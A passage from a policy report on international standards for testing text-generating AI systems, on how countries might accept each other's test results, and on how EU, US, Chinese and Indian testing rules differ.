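### What 42119-8 would fix and leave open

According to the proposal, the document will contain definitions, requirements and guidance for benchmarking and red teaming, and explain the strengths and limits of each. It will also cover how to analyse, interpret and document the results. The Network's guide leaves out red teaming and the interpretation of scores, so the document would add both.

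The scope is still fairly narrow. It covers only text-to-text systems, excluding images and speech. It also limits red teaming to attacks that a user can make through prompts, so it leaves out checks for whether someone has planted harmful examples in the training data or whether an attacker could reconstruct private training data from the model's output.

The proposers also decided not to set quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could test the chatbot with 200 questions and another with 3,000, and both might comply. If neither found a dangerous answer, the first could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of dangerous answers was below about 15 in a thousand, and the second that it was below one in a thousand. Both reports could say "tested in accordance with ISO/IEC 42119-8", so a hospital would have to look further to see the difference.

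The proposers expect consistent and reproducible assessments to make results easier to compare. In the Network's pilot, a requirement to document software settings would have shown readers the main cause of the gap between Singapore's and the American mathematics scores. It would not have prevented the gap unless the standard also prescribed the settings, which a standard without quantitative detail probably won't do.

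### The rest of the series

The 42119 series builds on an older one, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, for testing software of any kind.

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| 42119-3 | Verification and validation, for example by simulation or mathematical proof | Reported at the publication stage |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming of any kind of AI system | In development since April 2025 |
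| 42119-8 | Testing text-to-text generative AI | Preparatory stage |

iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025) includes the opening pages of the overview, which takes risk as its starting point. A tester first lists what could go wrong with the system and then chooses tests to match. For the hospital chatbot, the risk of outdated dosage advice would call for checks on the leaflets as well as on the model. Another risk is concept drift, in which the data a system receives changes over time and its performance declines. This could happen if patients started asking about a newly approved drug. The tester would then have a reason to repeat the tests after the chatbot went into use.

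The information on Part 3's status comes from MLCommons, which contributes to SC 42's work. MLCommons reports that Parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. It argues that such references lower the barrier for small companies and academic laboratories, since its benchmarks are open. The references are also good publicity for MLCommons, and a benchmark cited as an example may still not be valid in Kiswahili.

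Parts 7 and 8 overlap on red teaming. According to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from Germany's standards body DIN, Part 7 is assigned to a joint working group of SC 42 and the software engineering committee. Part 7 is meant to apply to any AI technology, and Part 8 to build on it for text systems. The proposers of Part 8 also promised to coordinate with ISO/IEC 23282, a project on evaluating language processing, and with a technical report on benchmarking. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 42106* shows that technical report entering publication in February 2026.

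This division keeps each document manageable, but a small laboratory may have to buy several to carry out one test. Part 2 alone relies on two parts of the older software series for some of its requirements. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in 2023 that finished standards could cost hundreds of pounds and refer to others that also cost money, and that outsiders usually could not see the drafts.

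### How the series differs from ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a full International Standard about the organisation. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), published by SGS, a company that sells certification, calls the testing series a complement to it. The two connect through a control in 42001's annex, under which a company defines and documents how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and by what criteria. The company picks the tests. The chatbot's supplier could therefore satisfy an auditor with a well-documented plan to ask 50 easy questions a year, if its own risk assessment didn't call for more.

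The 42119 documents are meant to help the supplier choose better tests, and an auditor who knew them could better question a weak test plan. But a management certificate still wouldn't be evidence about the product, and the supplier, the hospital or the law would still have to set the limit on dangerous answers.

SC 42 is also writing ISO/IEC 42003, guidance on putting the established management standard, 42001, into practice. MLCommons wants the guidance to present benchmarking as a routine part of development and use, instead of a single check before release. Routine benchmarking would suit a chatbot whose underlying model changes after a laboratory has tested it. Singapore, which is developing the testing standard internationally, has also adopted 42001 as a national standard and set up an accreditation programme for it.

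### ITU's standards and the joint work of the three bodies

ITU's membership includes 194 governments and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. It calls its standards recommendations. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) describes one, F.748.77, for large models that are trained on broad data and can serve many applications. Under this standard, testers work out what the assessment needs to show, prepare the test environment and data, run the tests, analyse the results and possibly publish them. They assess qualities including accuracy, reliability, security and usefulness in real applications. Testing tools should give consistent results, disclose their metrics and avoid favouring particular models.

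In principle, a developer could use F.748.77 to test the frontier model, and the hospital's supplier could use 42119-8 to test the chatbot built on it. The two standards may still overlap, because a developer's chatbot is often little more than its model with a text interface. The WTO's coherence principle is meant to prevent two international bodies from giving testers conflicting instructions. The workflow CADE describes is general enough to make an outright conflict unlikely, but that generality also means two laboratories could follow it and obtain very different scores.

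At its July 2026 summit, ITU also announced a focus group that will develop frameworks for AI agents' digital identity and for keeping agents' behaviour trustworthy and accountable, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). ITU's focus groups prepare material for later standards but do not approve standards, so a recommendation on testing agents is probably some way off. ITU held a workshop on AI benchmarking the same week, but only registered users can open the document on its outcomes (ITU, 2026), so researchers outside the membership can't easily find out what the participants concluded.

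ISO, IEC and ITU coordinate some of this work. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments from the joint statement they issued in Seoul on 2 December 2025: to take the social effects of AI into account when writing standards, to better understand how standards affect human rights, to strengthen an inclusive community of participants, and to work with companies on training and skills. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries at the summit, but ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports about 270 from 49.

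The statement sets no deadlines, budgets or targets for participation, so it would be hard to show that any of the three bodies had broken it. It links standards to conformity assessment as a way to build trust across borders but does not mention a common method for testing AI.

Their shared database is more immediately useful. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* reports that it covers over 700 AI standards and technical reports from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and others. A regulator in Nairobi could use it to find out that both F.748.77 and 42119-2 exist, which was harder when each body kept its own catalogue. The regulator would still have to work out which few of the 700 or more documents apply to a hospital chatbot.

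### Whether consensus is too slow

Developers update their models every few weeks, while an ISO/IEC standard can take three years, so a standard may be obsolete before anyone uses it. IDM's report on 42119-8, *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), also notes that the process takes several years. At an event alongside the April meeting, people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, NIST and other organisations discussed gaps in AI standards. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) records a recurring concern that assurance should keep pace with AI and still be practical.

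In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that standards to support the EU's AI Act should be ready by early 2025, but the first official reference to one appeared only in October 2026, more than two years after the Act became law. This delay is a counterexample to Lamanauskas's argument, made on behalf of ITU in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, that laws change slowly and technical standards are the quick and flexible alternative.

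Whether it matters that a standard is slow to make depends on what it contains. A list of this year's jailbreaks would date much faster than guidance on how to run a good test. A model update makes an old test result unreliable, but it doesn't usually change the method. Testers will still need to decide in advance what they want to find out, record their settings, check the marking and report uncertainty. The decisions to leave numbers of prompts out of 42119-8 and to build the series on general software-testing standards make more sense for this reason.

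This reply is weaker when the type of AI changes. The Network published its exercise on agents in July 2025, about a month after the ballot on 42119-8 closed. Testing an agent requires simulated tools and a record of the agent's actions, which a text-to-text test doesn't need. The standard could therefore come out as buyers are turning to products it doesn't cover. It would still be useful for the hospital's chatbot as long as the chatbot only answers in text and can't take actions such as booking appointments.

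A standard written in general terms stays current for longer, but it can leave out details that affect scores. The details that make a standard go out of date, such as how software extracts an answer, are often the ones that made laboratories' scores differ.

ISO/IEC also have faster types of document. The fixed ballots for a Technical Specification take 20 weeks, compared with 38 weeks of consultation for a full standard. A Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent market needs, is quicker still. The committee can adopt an outside organisation's existing document as a Publicly Available Specification after a single eight-week ballot, which requires only a simple majority of P-members voting. SC 42 could in theory adopt a guide like IMDA's starter kit this way in a few months. A Publicly Available Specification can last no more than six years before the committee must convert or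 withdraw it.

Both shortcuts take the final vote away from countries that are not P-members. This hurts a country that lacks the resources to take part in the committee's work but might still find the staff to read one finished draft. ISO/IEC also allow competing specifications on the same subject, so two incompatible ways of testing chatbots could both carry the ISO/IEC name, and a foreign regulator would have to ask which one a laboratory had used.

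Government institutes can move faster than either. The Network released its points of agreement in February 2026 and its first guide in July, helped by having only ten members and an American draft to start from. It can revise the guide without a worldwide ballot. But other countries had no formal say in the guide and have no duty under trade law to use it.

These routes can work in sequence, as when the 42119-8 proposal drew on the Network's exercises. Institutes can try out methods, and SC 42 can put those that work into a Technical Specification. Its P-members can later vote, by a two-thirds majority, to convert the specification into a full standard, followed by the usual ballots open to all national bodies. Those ballots would let the countries left out of the earlier votes take part, but by then laboratories may have used the method for years and be reluctant to change it.

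ISO/IEC rules also give a committee two options for a document that needs frequent changes. It can propose a maintenance agency, whose members the technical management board appoints, or it can develop the standard as a database. SC 42 could keep the test procedure in a stable text and put the list of known attacks, or of benchmarks that have become too easy, in a part that experts update every few months. The proposal for 42119-8 mentions neither a maintenance agency nor a database.

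## Accepting a test done in another country

A laboratory in Nairobi could follow ISO/IEC 42119-8 exactly, and a regulator abroad could still refuse its report. A standard describes how to run a test, but it doesn't require regulators to trust the laboratory that ran it. Regulators of chemicals, electrical goods, security software and medicines have dealt with this problem for decades, and their arrangements are the best guide to whether countries could accept each other's AI tests.

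### Data, certificates and decisions

Suppose a Kenyan laboratory tests the hospital chatbot, a certifier confirms that it meets a stated requirement, and Kenya's health regulator approves it. Tanzania could accept the test data, meaning the questions, answers and scores, and judge for itself whether the results are good enough. It could accept the certificate without looking at the data. Or it could accept Kenya's approval as sufficient for its own hospitals to use the chatbot.

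Accepting Kenya's test data would save Tanzania the cost of a second test, but Tanzania would still need people who can interpret the results. It would need far fewer experts if it accepted Kenya's decisions instead, but it would also have to accept Kenya's view of how many dangerous answers are tolerable.

Tanzania could do any of these with or without a promise from Kenya. Under mutual recognition, each country commits to accepting the other's results. Under reliance, one country uses another's assessment and gets no promise in return. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* gives the example of Viet Nam, which approves genetically engineered crops for food and feed on the basis of safety approvals from certain other authorities, without asking for more tests. Viet Nam can do this without persuading anyone to accept its own approvals.

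Reliance is easier to begin because it needs no treaty, and a country can stop whenever it loses confidence. But it does not make other countries more likely to accept reports from the relying country's own laboratories.

Trade law encourages regulators to accept foreign test results but rarely compels them to. Article 6.1 of the TBT Agreement requires WTO members to accept foreign results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. Article 9.1, also quoted in *Reducing Trade Transaction Costs* (Drake and Bayhaqi, 2011), says members should join international assessment systems "wherever practicable". A regulator who doubts a foreign laboratory has wide discretion to refuse under either article.

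### How accreditation builds trust

A regulator in Brussels can't visit every laboratory in the world, so it needs someone else to have checked them. These checks usually use ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff, show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty of its results, keep adequate records and, where possible, compare its results with those of other laboratories. The Network's pilot was such a comparison, and it exposed the software fault behind Singapore's low mathematics score.

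An accreditor assesses the laboratory against the standard and accredits it for a defined scope, so a laboratory accredited to test drinking water can't use that accreditation to support a chatbot test.

Teams from other accreditation bodies evaluate each accreditor against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Accreditors that pass can sign an arrangement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one such arrangement and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt mainly with certifiers, ran another. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) announced that a single body, registered in New Zealand, had replaced both organizations on 1 January 2026, with one arrangement that has the same scope as the previous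 two combined. Existing accreditations remain valid during the transition. Regional groups, including AFRAC for Africa and SADCA for southern Africa, still support the peer evaluations.

UKAS, the British accreditor, sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This is truer of accreditors than of governments, because the arrangement's signatories are accreditation bodies, and a regulator in the same country has no duty to follow them unless its own law requires it to. IAF therefore advises regulators to prepare to refer to the new arrangement in their laws and schemes.

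Some evidence suggests that these arrangements help poorer countries. Mangelsdorf studied trade between pairs of countries from 1999 to 2012, along with the spread of certificates for ISO 9000, the standards for quality management. Countries whose accreditors had signed the IAF arrangement traded significantly more, and the arrangement mattered particularly for trade among developing countries. The closest AI equivalent of an ISO 9000 certificate is one for ISO/IEC 42001, so the finding is weaker evidence about tests of chatbots or models.

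### Chemicals: accepting the data

The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs the clearest example of data acceptance. Under its Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, a government must accept, for its own assessment, data from a chemical safety study done in another participating country if the laboratory used the OECD's test guidelines and followed its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The laboratory must also come under a national inspection programme that the OECD has evaluated. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. A government with doubts about a foreign laboratory can ask that laboratory's country to inspect it.

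OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* lists 38 OECD members and seven other countries in the system: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Most of the seven are middle-income. To join, a country outside the OECD first becomes a provisional member. According to the OECD, it must then accept data from the other countries, though they don't have to accept its data. Three experts later visit to evaluate its inspection programme, and if the result is good, the OECD can invite it to join on equal terms. A country's membership applies only to the products its inspectors cover, so a country that doesn't monitor cosmetics laboratories can't insist that others accept its cosmetics data.

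The OECD has also estimated the savings, which few such arrangements do. Its 2019 calculation amounts to a simple formula. If companies launch *n* products a year, testing each costs *c*, they sell in *r* regions, and without the system each further region would refuse a share *p* of the data, then the yearly saving is

*n* × *c* × (*r* − 1) × *p*.

For new pesticides, the OECD used 11 products a year, €21.5 million each, 3.5 regions and a refusal rate of 35%. Counting only the 2.5 regions beyond the first, the saving is 11 × 21.5 × 2.5 × 0.35, or about €207 million a year. Industrial chemicals, pesticide paperwork and biocides, such as disinfectants, brought the total to €318 million, or roughly €309 million after costs. The 11 pesticides therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gross saving. The OECD now puts the yearly saving at about €410 million.

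The refusal rate is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody can observe what governments would do without the system. The OECD took it from industry surveys and considers it conservative. If the true rate were 10%, the pesticide saving would fall to about €59 million, still several times the cost of running the whole programme.

The formula can also be used to estimate what AI developers might save. Suppose a full test of the hospital chatbot costs €50,000 and the supplier sells it in three regions. At a 35% refusal rate, acceptance would save €35,000, which is trivial compared with the saving for a pesticide. But unlike a pesticide, whose chemistry stays the same, the chatbot may need testing again after each update. Frequent updates make acceptance harder to arrange, but they also increase the saving, which would reach €420,000 a year with 12 full tests.

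### Electrical products: accepting the certificate

The IECEE, a conformity assessment system within the IEC, runs the main international scheme for the safety of electrical goods. According to IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates*, the scheme is a multilateral agreement among countries and certification organisations and became part of the IEC in 1985.

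A Malaysian kettle manufacturer, for example, sends a sample to an approved laboratory, which tests it against the IEC standard. A national certification body then issues a certificate with the test report attached. To sell in another member country, the manufacturer can submit these documents to a certification body there, which can use them to grant its own approval. If a country's standard differs from the IEC's, perhaps because of its plugs or voltage, the country can declare the differences so that the laboratory can test for them too. Countries could declare the local part of the hospital chatbot's test in the same way.

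IEC (2026) reports that the CB Scheme has 54 member countries, 95 national certification bodies and 605 laboratories, and that 134,387 certificates were issued in 2025. *The CB Scheme statistics for 2025 now available* (2026), from the Norwegian testing company Nemko, puts the year's growth at 7.4%. Nemko also surveyed developing countries and found that about 60% accepted certificates or reports from IEC schemes as evidence of product safety or energy efficiency.

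How much money this saves is unclear. Drake and Bayhaqi, who tried to find out for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), proposed asking exporters how their compliance costs had changed, but member governments discouraged the survey because the data would be confidential and hard to collect. Companies also rarely record these costs separately, since they are spread across salaries and overheads.

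Drake and Bayhaqi counted certificates instead. Among the APEC economies that reported, the share of television imports covered by the IEC safety standard rose from 14.9% in 2006 to 94.5% in 2009. The number of television certificates stayed near 3,000 a year, although the total for all electrical products rose significantly. Manufacturers clearly find the scheme worth paying for, but the number of certificates doesn't show how much it saves them. Anyone planning a similar scheme for AI should collect cost data from the start.

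### IT security: issuing members and accepting members

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, a national scheme certifies it, and the other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise the certificate. Some members accept certificates but do not issue them.

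According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025. Half of them issue certificates. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists India, Malaysia and Turkey among the issuers, and Ethiopia, Indonesia and Pakistan among the countries that only accept certificates. Bangladesh and Ukraine joined as accepting members in 2025. An accepting member can buy certified products with some confidence and doesn't have to pay for a certification scheme. It may also take part in technical work, as the UK does. But its laboratories can't produce certificates that other members recognise unless they work under an issuing member's scheme. A country can remain an accepting member indefinitely, whereas a provisional member of the OECD's chemicals system is in a similar position only while it waits for its evaluation.

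Many of the national contacts are security or intelligence agencies, including Canada's Communications Security Establishment and Greece's National Intelligence Service. This is encouraging for frontier AI because it shows that such agencies can accept one another's technical findings, at least for commercial products.

Members can also lose interest in issuing certificates. The UK stopped in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre argued that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security and that there was little demand for certification. New Zealand gave up its issuing role in 2021. Regional law can also stop members from issuing certificates. atsec, a company that evaluates and certifies IT security, reports that national schemes in the EU could not issue new certificates from March 2026, because an EU-wide scheme had replaced them. Seven of the 18 issuing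 members were EU countries.

There seems to be no estimate of the arrangement's savings comparable to the OECD's. Certificates stay on the arrangement's main list for five years and then move to an archive, because members agreed in 2017 that mutual recognition should not last forever.

### Medicines: relying on the WHO

Many national medicines regulators can't assess every drug application in full. The World Health Organization (WHO) helps through prequalification, in which its assessors review a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy and inspect its manufacturing sites. The programme for medicines began in 2001, mainly to guide United Nations agencies that buy treatments for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis.

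National regulators can also use the WHO's work in their own approvals. If the manufacturer consents, the WHO shares its assessment and inspection reports with the regulator in confidence. The regulator aims to decide within 90 days. It can ask its own questions or refuse the medicine, and it remains responsible for the decision. This arrangement is reliance because the WHO doesn't promise to accept anything in return.

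A regulator in a small country learns more from the full reports than from a certificate, for instance whether the trials included patients like those in its country. Manufacturers also have to report changes to a prequalified medicine, so its approval doesn't automatically continue after a change.

An equivalent for AI would be a single international assessor that tested frontier models and shared its reports with any regulator that asked. No such body exists. The Network's members test models jointly, but they don't issue approvals, and a country outside the Network has no right to their records.

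### What carries over to frontier models

All of these arrangements depend on the system in use being the same as the one tested, but a frontier model seldom stays the same for long. ITU observes that annual certificates quickly become outdated. If a developer updated a model every week, a five-year certificate like those of the Common Criteria would cover about 260 versions, though the laboratory would have tested only one of them.

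A certificate for an AI model should therefore name the exact version and expire when that version goes out of use. Testing everything again after each update would be expensive, so the certifier could require a few core tests for small updates and a full test for large ones. This only works if someone defines in advance what counts as a large update. The amount of software changed is a poor guide, since a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may change behaviour more than a long list of technical fixes.

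It can also be hard to tell which version is in use. A regulator can check an open model by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file with the one in the test report, but mostly has to trust the developer when a closed model runs on the developer's servers. A contract could require the developer to keep the tested version available and give notice before changing it.

The lack of settled metrics is a more basic obstacle. The OECD could require acceptance of chemical data because governments had already agreed how to run the tests. iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, the catalogue entry for a European technical report, lists measurement and metrics among the difficulties of assessing AI. If two countries can't agree on what makes a model safe, neither will want to promise to accept the other's certificate. They could still accept each other's data if the records were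 complete enough for them to apply their own pass marks, so data seems the best place to begin.

Few laboratories are accredited to test AI, and accreditors need assessors who understand the tests. Accreditors could start with narrow scopes, such as running a fixed benchmark with documented settings. That would be much less ambitious than accrediting a laboratory to judge whether a frontier model is safe, but it would have been enough to catch the errors in the Network's pilot.

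Access to the models may be the hardest problem, since governments and accreditors can't solve it alone. A laboratory can buy a kettle to test, but it needs the developer's permission to test a closed frontier model before release. A recognition arrangement would do little for a Kenyan laboratory if developers gave early access only to the American and British institutes. The members would have to make equal access part of the agreement, or limit the agreement to models that anyone can use.

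Some results would also be too dangerous to circulate, such as detailed records of a model helping to design a weapon. These could be shared in confidential reports like the WHO's, though governments may be less willing to share weapons research than details of a malaria drug.

ITU describes one attempt to build something of this kind, the Open Alignment Assurance Initiative, which the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI leads. The plan is to link academic, company and national laboratories under a common protocol and to add laboratories where they are missing. A common protocol would help laboratories use the same methods, but regulators and buyers would still have to agree to use the results.

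### ISO/IEC 42006

The accreditation system already has one standard made for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. It builds on the general requirements for certifiers of management systems and, according to OIML, covers certifiers that assess organisations developing, deploying or offering AI. An accreditor can use it to check whether a certifier is competent to audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001. If the accreditor belongs to the global arrangement for this kind of certification, a buyer abroad has a reason to trust the certificate.

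Canada began trying out such a chain before either standard was finished. *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), written by the Schwartz Reisman Institute for the Standards Council of Canada, describes the pilot. In the first stage, one certifier accredited by the Council assessed one AI developer or user against the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and the Canadian government's impact assessment for algorithms.

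To show that it can test a model, the Nairobi laboratory would need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, with AI tests in its scope. ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that certify AI management systems, not laboratories that test models. Management system certificates will probably gain acceptance across borders sooner than test results because the standards and accreditors for them are ready. Buyers may then be tempted to accept a certificate in place of test results.

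### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

For some high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows an assessor established under another country's law to be authorised to do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country. The assessor must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

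The equivalence clause is fairly generous, since a Kenyan assessor would not have to match a European one in every detail, but the requirement for an agreement is much stricter. An assessor can't apply, however competent it is, unless its government has an agreement with the EU, and even then the Act says only that it "may" be authorised. *Article 39*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, links the article to Recital 127, which supports mutual recognition of assessment results regardless of where the assessor is based. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but an assessor can't use one to avoid the article's conditions.

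Article 39 is also limited in scope. Providers of many high-risk systems may assess their own systems, so they don't need a notified body. The article belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, while the duties of frontier model developers are in a separate chapter that doesn't use notified bodies. A fully authorised Kenyan assessor could therefore examine certain AI systems for the European market, but it could not certify any frontier model they were built on.

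### A report from Nairobi

Suppose a laboratory in Nairobi has the staff and computing power to test the hospital chatbot. It asks 3,000 questions in English and Kiswahili, finds no dangerous answers and writes a careful report. The supplier sends the report to a regulator in Brussels, where the chatbot needs a notified body's assessment, and to a private hospital in New York that is thinking of buying the chatbot. The regulator or the hospital could refuse the report at several points.

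| What they check | Why Brussels might refuse | Why New York might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's competence | Its accreditation does not cover AI tests | The same, or the hospital has never heard of the accreditor |
| The accreditor's standing | It has not signed the global arrangement for testing | The same, though the hospital can overlook this |
| The method | It does not address the AI Act's requirements | The hospital's tender asks for another benchmark |
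| The version | The supplier has updated the chatbot since the test | The same |
| The patients | They write in French or Dutch | They write in Spanish or use American drug names |
| The pass mark | One dangerous answer in a thousand is too many | The hospital's insurer wants a lower limit |
| Legal authority | The EU has no agreement with Kenya under Article 39 | Usually none is needed for a private purchase |

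The laboratory can address problems with the method and its own accreditation, and it can add questions in French or Spanish, though this costs money. The supplier can make sure the report covers the current version by sending it before the next update or paying for a new test. Only governments can make the agreement that Article 39 requires. Without one, a report could pass every other check in Brussels and still not count as a notified body's assessment.

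The supplier could still include the foreign test report in its technical file, and a European notified body could use it to decide what to examine more closely. The body would be free to repeat the tests, and the supplier would have to pay for the body's assessment either way.

The New York hospital has more freedom. It could accept the English results, discard the Kiswahili ones and pay a local laboratory to ask a few hundred questions in Spanish. If it doubted the Nairobi laboratory, it could rerun a random 200 of the English questions on the same version and compare the answers. This would cost far less than a full test, but it would only be possible if the Nairobi laboratory had kept complete records and the supplier still had that version running.

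## Why national requirements differ

Some of the reasons for refusing the Nairobi report are technical, and the laboratory could address them by running more tests. Others depend on what foreign authorities require. Differences between national requirements matter most for the frontier model underlying the chatbot, because its developer offers the same model in many countries and each may want different evidence about it.

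Four kinds of obstacle make national requirements hard to align. Laws differ in what they cover and whom they bind. Countries tolerate different amounts of risk. Governments and developers keep some tests and results secret, and both have commercial or strategic reasons to favour certain tests. A technical standard can reduce some of the problems caused by differing laws and secrecy, but it can't determine how much risk a country should accept and can do little about commercial or strategic rivalry.

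### Harmonised standards in the EU

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms these developers must address: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, loss of human control over the model, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material. The Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines.

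The EU usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European bodies write these at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission checks each standard against the law before citing it in the Official Journal. This citation creates the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 now gives. For high-risk AI systems, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

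The standards for the EU AI Act are late. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025. European Parliament Research gives the second as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give it as August 2026, but most were unfinished on either date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets them skip the final vote on a delayed draft if its public enquiry goes well, and leave any comments for the next version. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The others were still in development a week later.

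The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the preamble, delays in standards and national arrangements made compliance harder than expected. Most of the requirements were due to begin in August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products begin eight months later.

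By October 2026 there was no European standard for frontier models, and the European Commission had not asked anyone to write one. No official European text therefore sets out the "standardised protocols" mentioned in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice. Following the code helps them show compliance, but it does not create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

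### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security that applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations suited to each risk, and also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The methods listed include benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test these models.

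Signatories also have to try hard to bring out what the model can do, a process testers call elicitation. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the rule as matching this effort to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If a criminal group could give the model hacking tools and a large computing budget, a test without them would underestimate the danger.

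Outside evaluators must also take part in testing before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions, for a model comparable to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce. After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe.

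Under the code, developers set their own pass marks. Each developer defines measurable levels of risk, explains which are acceptable, adds a safety margin and proceeds only if the model stays within its limits. It then sends the AI Office a report with all the relevant results, an explanation of how it scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, though the Office can ask for more. If one output in ten showed a fault, five random samples would have a 59% chance of missing it.

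The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, and no large Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the EU AI Act and show their compliance in another way.

The AI Office began enforcement in late August 2026 by sending its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them concerned independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers'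 own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power.

### The United States, China and India

The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed), has no comparable powers. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it the job of developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry write voluntary standards. The centre also represents the country abroad. In February 2026 NIST announced that it would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for approaches based on "gold-standard measurement science". It also noted that the members' points of agreement reflected much of the centre's own work.

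Some US states set legal requirements rather than only issuing guidance. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, lets large frontier developers choose their own tests but requires them to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators and take account of national and international standards.

China regulates the answers that generative AI services give the public. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, wrote in 2024 that Chinese providers must ensure that generated content upholds "core socialist values", while the EU's AI law centres on fundamental rights. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the detailed requirements in February 2024 in TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

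TC260-003 sets unusually specific quantities. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy and commercial secrets. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second limit stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. These tests do little to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, discusses such misuse and loss of control, but it is guidance.

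India requires the least. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes India's 2025 guidelines as non-binding principles that build on existing laws and institutions rather than a single AI act. The testing framework its IT ministry released in July 2026 gives laboratories a tool, but developers don't have to use it. The New Delhi commitments are also voluntary.

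| | Legal force | Main concern in testing | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding Act, voluntary code | Large-scale harm from the most advanced models | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
| US | Federal guidance, some state laws | Security, and catastrophic risk in California | The developer |
| China | Binding rules, with a recommended standard | Content shown to the public | The standard |
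| India | Non-binding guidelines | No set test for frontier models | Nobody |

### What a standard can do about different laws

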